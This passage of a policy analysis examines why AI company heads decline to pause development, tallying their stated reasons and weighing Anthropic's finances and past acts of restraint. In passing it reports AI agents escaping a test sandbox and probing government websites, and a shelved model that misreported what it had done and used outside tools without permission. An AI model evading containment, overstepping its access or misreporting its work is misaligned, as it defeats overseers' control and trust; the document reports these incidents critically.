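Nolan also reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mandatory insurance might therefore not make up for the limits of liability in the worst cases, which is relevant to Zuckerberg's case against coordination.

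### Could Anthropic afford to stop?

Anthropic would still owe most of its bills during a pause. The company has promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, Mills reports. Missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, force it to repay debt sooner and endanger its access to computing power. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would put huge pressure on margins.

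Mills puts the commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. By the time the shares began trading in November, EconoTimes gave a figure of $900.9 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion between July and September. At that rate, $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue. Revenue rose by 45% over those three months, and Anthropic is betting that it will grow much larger, so the company can't easily accept several years without growth.

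A pause of a few months would be much easier to afford. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He also considers the company profitable, attributing its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting effect of its rising share price. Losing every customer for a quarter would have cost Anthropic revenue equal to about 13% of its cash. A training pause would do far less immediate damage, since the company could keep selling its existing models. The more serious loss would come later, if customers left for better models and did not return. Lack of money would therefore be a poor reason to refuse a three-month pause, though it might be a good reason to refuse a three-year one.

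Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving a launch, boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on computing bills, promises to customers, cash and staff pay. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023, when it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Sharma also wants companies to settle who can impose a delay, who can override it, and what happens to a manager who ignores it. At Anthropic, Amodei and the officer responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision on whether its risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some of the reports.

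Amodei could not easily blame shareholders if he refused to pause. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary investors can sell their shares if they dislike a delay, but they can't vote the founders out. The commercial pressure on Amodei comes mainly from customers, suppliers and the need to raise more money, and he could choose to resist some of it. On 19 November, the first day of trading, he said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development.

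### Slowing down while going public

The three companies whose heads spoke up most readily in September were at different stages of going public. SpaceX had gone public in June, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, so Musk already had public shareholders when he endorsed Amodei's essay. Anthropic was six weeks from publishing its prospectus. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing its safety work.

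Anthropic was raising money to build larger models in the same weeks that it wrote about possibly having to stop building them. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, observed that the company's June offer to slow down if others did followed the draft registration statement and a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Bloomberg at around that time that training and running models involves "a really big upfront cost".

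A cynic would say the talk of slowing down was good publicity for the offering. It presented Anthropic as the responsible choice and its models as frighteningly powerful, and it committed the company to very little. But Anthropic's value depends on growth, so investors who took Amodei at his word might have paid less for the shares. If he had cared only about the price, he would probably have been safer saying nothing until November.

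Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and cites as evidence that "He is not worried enough to delay going public." That evidence is weaker than it appears, because selling shares does not itself make a model more dangerous, and a delay would not have slowed Anthropic's training while the company had well over $100 billion to spend. The offering matters more for its later effects, because it brings in money that Anthropic will spend largely on computing power and makes the company's staff and new shareholders richer when growth is fast.

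Altman did better by Karpf's test, because he delayed the share offering. His stated reason is plausible, since OpenAI was still dealing with the escape of its agents in September, and a share offering takes up much of management's attention. But the delay may also have suited OpenAI commercially. Karpf describes Anthropic as "beating OpenAI at its own game", and Parekh writes that Anthropic had turned from the Pepsi of the industry into the Coke. A company in second place might well prefer to sell its shares after a better year. If OpenAI had gone ahead, it would also have had to describe the July escape in its risk factors, with legal liability for any mistake. Altman could have had all these reasons, and the delay alone doesn't show which of them moved him.

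### Whom a slowdown would protect

Karpf objects more broadly that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

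The comparison fairly describes a voluntary scheme in which the company chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them. Karpf adds that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Amodei also asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. That would meet part of this objection, but the law would still have to settle who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

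EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a commentary first published by The Conversation, lists several ways in which the leading companies might gain from a slowdown:

- It could put off stricter legislation, such as the ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed.
- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.
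- Companies that have spent enormous sums on their existing models would have time to earn the money back.
- A safety pause could be "a convenient public reason for a plateau" if progress was stalling anyway for lack of training data and data centres.

The suggestion about a plateau fits the evidence worst. Amodei complained in September that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, and OpenAI had just begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The point about smaller competitors is much stronger. A rule that costs every developer $100 million a year would barely affect Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. Such a rule might still be a good one. The cost of clinical trials also helps established drug companies by keeping small competitors out, but few people think drugs should go untested.

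A wish to protect the leaders also explains Amodei's proposal better than it explains the replies to it. If Karpf is right that Anthropic was winning, Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown that might have kept them behind. They could have been thinking of newcomers and Chinese developers rather than Anthropic, or of the legislation they hoped to avoid, or they could have meant what they wrote.

Anthropic answers the charge of self-interest by saying that its income serves its mission. In its constitution for Claude, it argues that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei writes in the September essay that Anthropic set out to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". If it failed commercially, other companies would have less reason to copy its precautions.

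The argument about influence is reasonable. Amodei's essay drew public replies from his main competitors within a day, and it would probably have attracted less notice if he had run a small research institute. The argument about paying for research is weaker for a company with $131 billion in hand, unless the research needs the largest models and most of that money goes to training them. Neither argument sets an obvious limit, because more revenue will always pay for more research and bring more influence. A leader who relies on these arguments should therefore be able to say how much revenue would be enough.

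### How one interest can produce opposite answers

The leaders who refuse to pause also propose slowing down together. Even a company interested only in profit might do both, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a company earns $100 a year from its customers and is contracted to pay $90 for computing power, leaving a profit of $10. Of that $90, $50 goes to running its models for customers and $40 to research. If it pauses alone and 30% of its customers leave for newer models elsewhere, its revenue drops to $70. It still owes $90 for computing power, so it loses $20.

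If every company pauses, customers have no better product to switch to, so revenue stays at $100. The computing power once used for research becomes available. If the company uses half of it to serve more customers at the same rate as before, it earns another $40 and its profit rises to $50. This assumes that enough customers are waiting, which is plausible because Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated its computing needs.

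So the company should refuse to pause alone and welcome a joint pause. A leader who sincerely feared a careless rival would do the same, so evidence of that fear will often fit a financial motive as well. The example also shows why the plaintiffs in *Buist* can suspect that subscribers would pay for a slowdown without thinking the leaders are lying about the danger.

The example leaves out that investors valued Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars because they expected its models to become far more useful. Karpf notes that the company was advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue available if it could sell to every possible customer. A halt lasting years would put much of that revenue out of reach, even if every rival kept to it. A purely commercial company in Anthropic's position would therefore refuse to stop alone, support a mild slowdown that bound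 everybody, and oppose a long joint halt. Amodei's position in September was close to that. In December he said he would accept a verifiable global pause, which fits less well, though he thought such a pause very unlikely.

A company that is behind might calculate differently, and the design of the slowdown would matter a great deal to it. A limit on how fast every company may improve its models would keep the companies in roughly the same order, which benefits the leader, while a cap on how capable a model may be would let the others catch up. In his second step, Amodei mentions limits on the rate of progress, which would favour whoever is ahead when the limits begin.

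## How often is each reason given?

The heads of frontier AI companies mostly say they will not pause because of what others would do. Between March 2023 and December 2026, they gave reasons for not stopping or slowing down in at least 19 public statements. Fourteen of these cited distrust of others. One mentioned the law, and none plainly said that a halt would cost the speaker's own company too much money. The numbers are small, and Amodei made seven of the statements.

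### What researchers have counted

No published study appears to count the reasons company heads give for refusing a pause, though a few count something similar. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) started with 19 AI executives and investors and found 32 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters by them on technology and society. He kept 14, two by each of the seven people who had written most, and labelled them sentence by sentence. Some labels marked faith in technology, and others marked how the writer dealt with a worry about AI, such as by acknowledging it, refuting it or changing the subject.

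Ten of the 14 texts both promised an almost utopian future and treated technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. The most common response to a worry was to acknowledge it, but often only as a lead-in to more optimism. The texts varied widely, though, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on the Responsible Scaling Policy were unusually cautious.

None of the labels covers competitors, China or the law. The closest one, for passages that accept a risk because the benefits outweigh it or because progress requires it, resembles the lost-benefits reason. Pérez-Urbina also left out most spoken remarks and anything shorter than 750 words, so Musk and Hassabis had no eligible texts. Those limits suit a close study of language, but they would exclude most refusals to pause, because leaders usually give them in interviews, hearings and short posts.

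*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, covers some of that spoken material. It finds that industry witnesses "frequently" invoked competition and hostility between countries. One of them, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. But a witness can bring up China for many purposes, and the reasons Altman gave the Senate in May 2023 for disagreeing with the pause letter were not about China.

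The best-known work on the rhetoric of the AI race is by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a US-China race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". According to an article in Transformer, based on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal, from building data centres faster to loosening copyright rules on training data. The article also traces the argument to well before anyone asked for a pause. In 2017 Altman sought billions of dollars from the US government for OpenAI, and warned intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors.

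So the companies cited China when asking for money and resisting regulation long before they cited it as a reason they could not slow down. That might make us suspicious of the later argument, but we would also expect it if the people making the argument had believed it all along.

According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people in the West are "increasingly" using the race narrative to justify progress at all costs, and the real race is mainly between American companies. The first claim is about frequency, and 30 mentions in a single document can't establish a trend.

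Two other studies count or classify different things. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) identifies four themes in the statements of influential technology commentators. *Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI has used words such as "safety" and "alignment" with general and academic audiences. Neither study was meant to explain why leaders refuse to pause.

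### Which statements qualify

The count below includes statements with a known date in which someone then running a frontier AI company or its parent gave a reason for not stopping or slowing development. Each leader has one entry per occasion, and an entry can include several of the eight kinds of reason. "Rival company" includes the claim that others would build the technology anyway, even if the speaker did not call them careless. "No need" includes the claim that existing models are not dangerous enough to justify a pause.

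The count should also include conditional offers to pause, with their conditions as the reasons, because a leader who would stop if China did is explaining why he won't stop otherwise. Amodei's post of 6 December can be read as both an offer and a refusal. AsiaOne's headline was that America should pause only if China does too, while Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, presented the post as qualified support for a pause.

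Most of the statements have come up already, but four need some explanation:

- **Suleyman, November 2023.** Mustafa Suleyman then ran Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own large models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit he said that he saw no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 posed catastrophic risks, and that they were clearly valuable to people. He did not rule out a pause, and thought the question would need serious consideration within about five years.
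- **Altman, May 2025.** He asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites alongside senators' remarks about beating China. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how a European-style approval process would affect the race, Altman said it would be disastrous.
- **Amodei, May 2025.** He told Axios that nobody could stop the train by stepping in front of it, and that the only thing that would work was to steer it.
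- **Amodei, January 2026.** In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them.

The count excludes company documents, such as Anthropic's scaling policies, and remarks by people who did not run a company, such as Kaplan and LeCun. It also excludes Huang, because Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Sutskever, because he signed the May 2023 essay as OpenAI's chief scientist, before he led a company of his own.

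Several well-known statements from September 2026 don't qualify because they contain no reason for refusing to pause. One is Altman's post of 13 September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought maintaining confidence in American companies was worth the drawbacks of focusing on safety, which is an argument for slowing down. Nadella also welcomed pacing, but objected to letting a few companies control it. According to Huamani, Suleyman objected that month to treating AI models as if they were people.

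### The statements

| Leader | Date | Occasion | Reasons | Stopping alone or together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | March 2023 | *Hard Fork* podcast | Rival company | Alone |
| Altman | April 2023 | Event at MIT | No need | Together |
| Musk | April 2023 | Fox News interview | Rival company | Alone |
| Altman | 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing | No need; no use for the time | Together |
| Altman | 22 May 2023 | Essay on superintelligence | Rival company; unverifiable compliance; lost benefits | Together |
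| Musk | July 2023 | Launch of xAI | Rival company | Alone |
| Suleyman | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | No need; lost benefits | Together |
| Altman | May 2025 | Senate hearing | Rival state | Together |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Axios interview | Rival company | Alone |
| Musk | June 2025 | Talk to young founders | Rival company | Alone |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | Davos interview | Rival company; rival state | Together |
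| Hassabis | January 2026 | "The Day After AGI" | Rival company | Alone |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "The Day After AGI" | Rival state; unverifiable compliance | Together |
| Amodei | January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Rival company; rival state; unverifiable compliance | Both |
| Amodei | 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Rival state; unverifiable compliance; law; lost benefits; no use for the time | Together |
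| Amodei | 13 September 2026 | CBS interview | Lost benefits | Together |
| Zuckerberg | 15 September 2026 | Post on X | No need | Together |
| Amodei | 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Rival state; lost benefits; no need | Together |
| Amodei | 6 December 2026 | Post on X | Rival state; unverifiable compliance | Together |

Some of these entries were easy to classify, such as a sentence from November in which Amodei gave three separate reasons. His September essay was harder to classify. He wrote in it that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", which covers two reasons, lost benefits and a rival state. But the entry for "no use for the time" refers to his view of a pause in 2023, and he no longer thinks that reason applies.

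The totals are as follows. A statement with two or three distrust reasons counts only once in the row for any distrust reason.

| Reason | All (19) | Without Amodei (12) | 2023–2024 (7) | 2025–2026 (12) | Alone (7) | Together (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | 9 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Rival state | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Unverifiable compliance | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **Any distrust reason** | **14** | **8** | **4** | **10** | **7** | **8** |
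| Law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost benefits | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| No need | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| No use for the time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns add up to 20 statements because *The Adolescence of Technology* is in both. Its point about rival companies counts under stopping alone, and its points about authoritarian states and enforcement count under stopping together.

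### What changes without Amodei

Distrust is the most common kind of reason, whether or not Amodei's statements are counted. It appears in 14 of the 19 statements (about three-quarters) and in eight of the 12 by other leaders (two-thirds).

Leaving out Amodei changes the mix of distrust reasons much more. Mentions of a rival state fall from seven to two, and mentions of unverifiable compliance from five to one. One of the two remaining rival-state mentions is Hassabis's "I think so", a reply to an interviewer who had supplied the condition that every country join. The other is Altman's answer to Cruz. On this evidence, Amodei is the only company head who has regularly raised China himself to explain why he won't slow down further.

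Amodei also tends to give more reasons per statement, an average of 2.4 compared with 1.4 for everyone else. His seven statements contain 17 of the 34 reasons in the table. Three of them are long essays, which have more room for reasons than a reply to a reporter does. That may make him seem to rely more on distrust, law and lost benefits than a leader who has explained himself less.

### Careless rivals, law and money

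Few of these statements make the full rival-wins argument, which is that less careful developers would set the pace. Nine mention rival companies, but only Musk, in his Fox News interview, clearly describes a competitor as less careful, when he complains about Larry Page's attitude to safety. The others mostly make the weaker point that somebody else would carry on. Altman told ABC News in March 2023 that he worried other developers would not apply some of the safety limits OpenAI used, but he did not give this as a reason not to pause. The full argument comes mainly from Anthropic's policy documents, which do not carry leaders' names.

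We counted 14 statements that give distrust as a reason. In three of them, Musk (July 2023 and June 2025) and Amodei (May 2025) said little more than that nobody could stop AI. If we treat those three as expressing a belief that AI is inevitable instead of distrust, the count falls to 11.

Amodei gave the only legal reason, writing in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. Altman raised antitrust law the same week, but he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, so his remark is not a reason for refusing to pause.

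The count for money is zero partly because the counting rule is strict. Amodei's January 2026 warning about the "trap" of AI's profits was about everybody's incentives, not just Anthropic's. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would avoid "sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice it. A more generous reader could count both, making two of 19, but excluding Amodei would return the count to zero.

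Company heads speak more freely about commercial reasons for speed when the question is about investment. In July 2024 Pichai told investors that underinvesting in AI was a far greater risk than overinvesting. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. These remarks are not in the table because neither man was answering a question about safety or a pause. But both argued that their companies should not go more slowly because they might miss out on an enormously valuable technology. The zero in the table therefore reflects how leaders answer people who are worried about danger, and is poor evidence that they don't think about money.

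### Before and after 2025

Distrust appears in four of the seven statements from 2023 and 2024 and in ten of the 12 from 2025 and 2026. This comparison is largely between different speakers, because Amodei has no entries in the earlier period and seven in the later one. The increase therefore may not mean that leaders have come to rely on distrust more. Without Amodei, distrust appears in four of the five later statements, but five statements are too few to say much about a trend.

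Altman's statements changed over time. In 2023 he first objected to the letter's approach, then argued in his essay that there were too many developers to stop. Two years later he gave the race with China as his reason for not slowing down. The letter had asked all labs to pause, whereas Cruz asked about regulation and an American lead, so the different questions may explain the change in his answers as much as any change in his views.

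None of the texts counted from before 2025 gives a rival state as a reason, but this also depends on the rule for inclusion. A looser rule would include texts that argue for staying ahead of authoritarian countries without discussing a slowdown, such as Altman's July 2024 article in the *Washington Post* and Amodei's January 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed testing frontier models much as regulators test aircraft. He thought stronger measures might become necessary fairly soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

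Adding these three texts would raise the number that cite a rival state from seven of 19 to ten of 22, and the number that cite any distrust reason from 14 to 17. One of the ten would then come from the earlier period. Leaders were talking about China by 2024, but it was not yet a standard answer to calls to slow down.

### Alone and together

All seven statements about stopping alone cite rival companies as the only reason. Of the 13 about stopping together, eight include a reason based on distrust, usually about a rival state or the difficulty of checking compliance. The other five are based only on claims that a pause is unnecessary, that the time would be useless or that people would lose the benefits of AI.

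The pattern is roughly what one would expect from the reasons themselves, but the contrast is probably too neat. Musk and Amodei did not always specify whether they meant a halt by one company or by all of them. A remark that others would carry on naturally looks like an argument against stopping alone, so the reason given partly determined which column a remark went in.

The five statements without a distrust reason are two by Altman and one by Suleyman, all from 2023, Zuckerberg's post, and Amodei's CBS interview. The first three largely reflect how weak models were then. Zuckerberg's is the only recent one by someone who does not cite distrust elsewhere in the table.

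### How far to trust the numbers

The true number of refusals is certainly higher than 19, because famous statements are much easier to find than remarks at company meetings or in local newspapers, and statements in English are easier to find than those in other languages. Altman, Amodei and Musk made 14 of the 19. The count excludes Hassabis's explanation of why he did not sign the 2023 letter, because the date of his explanation is uncertain. Including it would add one to the total for a rival state and one to the total for unverifiable compliance.

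Searching for refusals also tends to turn up the most quotable ones. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), an earlier collection of statements, has a similar limitation. It was based on a search for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so it could show that such people existed in both countries but not how common they were. Likewise, the table is good evidence that leaders have given each of these reasons except money, but much weaker evidence of how often they give them.

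The interviewer's question also strongly affects which reasons are given. Pichai talked about what the other companies would do because a podcast host had imagined him emailing his engineers. Very few interviewers have asked about a world in which everyone has stopped, where the reasons based on distrust would not apply. If more did, we would probably hear more about lost benefits and perhaps about money.

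The table also counts a reason the same whether the leader spent a clause or a whole essay on it. Amodei's brief remark about legal difficulties counts as much as his argument about China, which he returned to in November and December. Leaving out the shorter mentions would reduce the total for law to zero and widen the lead of distrust. The table would still omit reasons that a leader has but never gives.

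## Do leaders act as if they believe their reasons?

Nobody else can directly check whether Altman or Amodei believes what he says about his rivals, so we have to infer it from his conduct. An act is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere leader would be more likely to do it than an insincere one. Suppose a sincere leader would delay a worrying model 60% of the time and an insincere one 30% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a delay should think the leader is 67% likely to be sincere. If both would certainly have delayed, perhaps because the model had just attacked a government website, the delay is not evidence of sincerity.

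An act that would go against the interests of a leader who didn't mean what he said is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, because insincere leaders are less likely to do it. Private letters also help, because a writer has less reason to pose for a reader he trusts. Lobbying is useful evidence too, because a leader who says that only common rules would let him slow down has often had the chance to support some.

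### What the founders wrote in private

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity he had paid for into a business. The lawsuit made years of the founders' correspondence public. OpenAI published some of the emails to defend itself, and Musk's lawyers filed others with the court.

On 25 May 2015, more than six months before they announced OpenAI, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would receive start-up-like pay if the project succeeded. He added that they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation".

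Altman made much the same argument in public in 2023. When he wrote to Musk, he had no AI company to protect and nobody was asking him to stop. This is strong evidence that he did not invent the argument to fend off calls for a pause. But he was also pitching to Musk, who was rich and already feared Google, so he had a reason to mention Google whatever he thought of it himself. He named Google as a rival and proposed to beat it, but did not claim that it would be careless.

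Musk's fear of Google looks real. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won, which fits what he told Fox News seven years later. But in 2017, when the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company, Musk wanted to control it, at least at first. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that September. They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also asked Altman in the email whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

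Brockman wrote about money more frankly in his journal, which the court unsealed in January 2026. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

These papers show both fear and ambition, often in the same person. Fear explains why the founders wanted a second lab, but not why each cared so much about running it. We can't tell from the emails whether any of them would have stayed out if Google had promised to be careful. The selection is also partial, because each side released what helped its case, and hardly any comparable correspondence from Amodei or Hassabis is public.

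The trial did not settle what the founders' motives were. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground.

### What holding back has cost

Companies have held back on their own several times, which gives some idea of what restraint costs.

| Act | Length | Likely cost | Did rivals gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022–23 | About six months | The chance to launch the first popular chatbot | Yes, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime |
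| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Indefinite for that model | Sales to other customers, and up to $100 million in free use | Not visibly |
| OpenAI pauses training, late July 2026 | Two weeks | Lost research time | A little at most |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | 11 days | Lost research time, with its best models switched off | A little at most |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Permanent, but a successor came out in November | Roughly a month without a new flagship | A little at most |
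| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 | Continuing | Staff time, exposed secrets and unwelcome findings | Not visibly |

The oldest case is the only one in which a rival clearly benefited. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure it was safe. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Claude in March 2023. By then ChatGPT was the name most people knew. Anthropic was a small company with few customers to lose, but it gave up the chance to reach the public before ChatGPT.

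Anthropic worried that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered the model to about 50 organisations, many of which maintain software that others depend on, so that they could repair the flaws first. About a week later, OpenAI offered a restricted cybersecurity model, but OpenAI does not seem to have overtaken Anthropic. Qureshi (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* that Altman conceded in August that OpenAI had fallen behind rivals such as Anthropic.

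Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. It has told investors that it underestimated its computing needs, so it might not have been able to serve a very large model to everybody anyway. The restriction also applied only to customers, not to Anthropic's own researchers. If they use the model to build the next one, the restriction protects the public from misuse but does not slow frontier development.

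OpenAI's pauses interrupted development. The second came after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot on 20 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped all use of them, which must have held up much of the research that depended on those models.

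But the company was under heavy pressure to do something. By then it had admitted to dozens of incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. It had also announced better security on 18 August, and the new escape showed that the improvements were not good enough. An executive who cared only about lawsuits and reputation would probably have paused too, so the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI could stop but much weaker evidence of why it did.

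OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A company that believed every pause would let somebody worse win the race would be unlikely to announce in advance that it expected more pauses.

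According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training restarted on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed. If both dates are right, OpenAI had been training again for three weeks by then, which supports the leaders' complaint that nobody can tell whether a competitor has stopped.

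In the same weeks, OpenAI gave up a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

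Zuckerberg and Huang could cite this decision as support for their view. Customers do not want an agent that lies about its work, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have shelved it as a bad product. OpenAI also did not promise to train more slowly when it gave up this release. It said it would concentrate on making later models safer, and it expected them to be even more capable.

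Embedded evaluators cost less than any of this, but they can embarrass their host. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that METR's researchers thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Amodei had been warning about this, so the finding supported his argument, but it also quantified his own company's part in the problem.

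These cases refute the strongest version of the claim that no company can hold back alone. Within about three months, OpenAI lost 25 days of training and a flagship release, yet it remained a frontier company. Anthropic lost six months at the start and was ahead by 2026. But the cases don't refute the more careful version, that no company can pause alone for long enough to solve hard problems. Karnofsky was talking about years when he rejected a lone pause, and no frontier company has tried even one year. A company can clearly stop alone for a few weeks, so a leader who says he "can't" should say how long a stop he means.

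### How they treat laws that would bind their rivals

In 2024, a California bill became the first big test of Altman's private promise to support all regulation. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required any developer that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and submit to audits. The state could have sued companies that failed to comply. The bill would have applied to all the large American developers, so none of them could have gained an advantage over the others by skipping these precautions.

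OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have covered his own company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

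Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote during the dispute that Altman, their former boss, had often called for regulation but now opposed it when some was on offer. Altman could consistently support national rules and reject a state's. But in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state AI laws and work with the companies through a voluntary partnership. Such a partnership cannot bind a careless rival, so OpenAI would have had good reason to ask for something stricter if fear of such a rival had been its main concern.

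Anthropic's record is better but imperfect. It first asked Wiener to weaken the bill, especially by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of its changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Two years later, in a passage that Lifland quotes and supports, Amodei says he wants the government to be able to block the training of a dangerous model. That reverses his company's earlier view of enforcement before harm. He can say that the models have changed, which is similar to how he explains why he once saw no use for a pause.

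California's next bill, Senate Bill 53, was much less demanding. Signed by Newsom in September 2025, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they met comparable federal or European standards. The endorsement committed Anthropic to little new, since it already published such a framework, and the law slows nobody down. But the law also obliges competitors to do what Anthropic was doing voluntarily, as someone worried about less careful companies would want.

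The same law is partial evidence against the suspicion that AI leaders support safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei defends it and New York's RAISE Act by pointing out that both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute how much these exemptions help them, according to Lawfare. Even so, an executive who mainly wanted to keep out small competitors would not choose to exempt them.

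The companies differ more sharply in their political spending than in their public statements. Leading the Future, a political action committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, campaigns for a light national framework and against state rules. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year, and the committee soon singled out Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The money was the couple's own, but Brockman is OpenAI's president and represented the company at the White House when it signed the accord on superintelligence.

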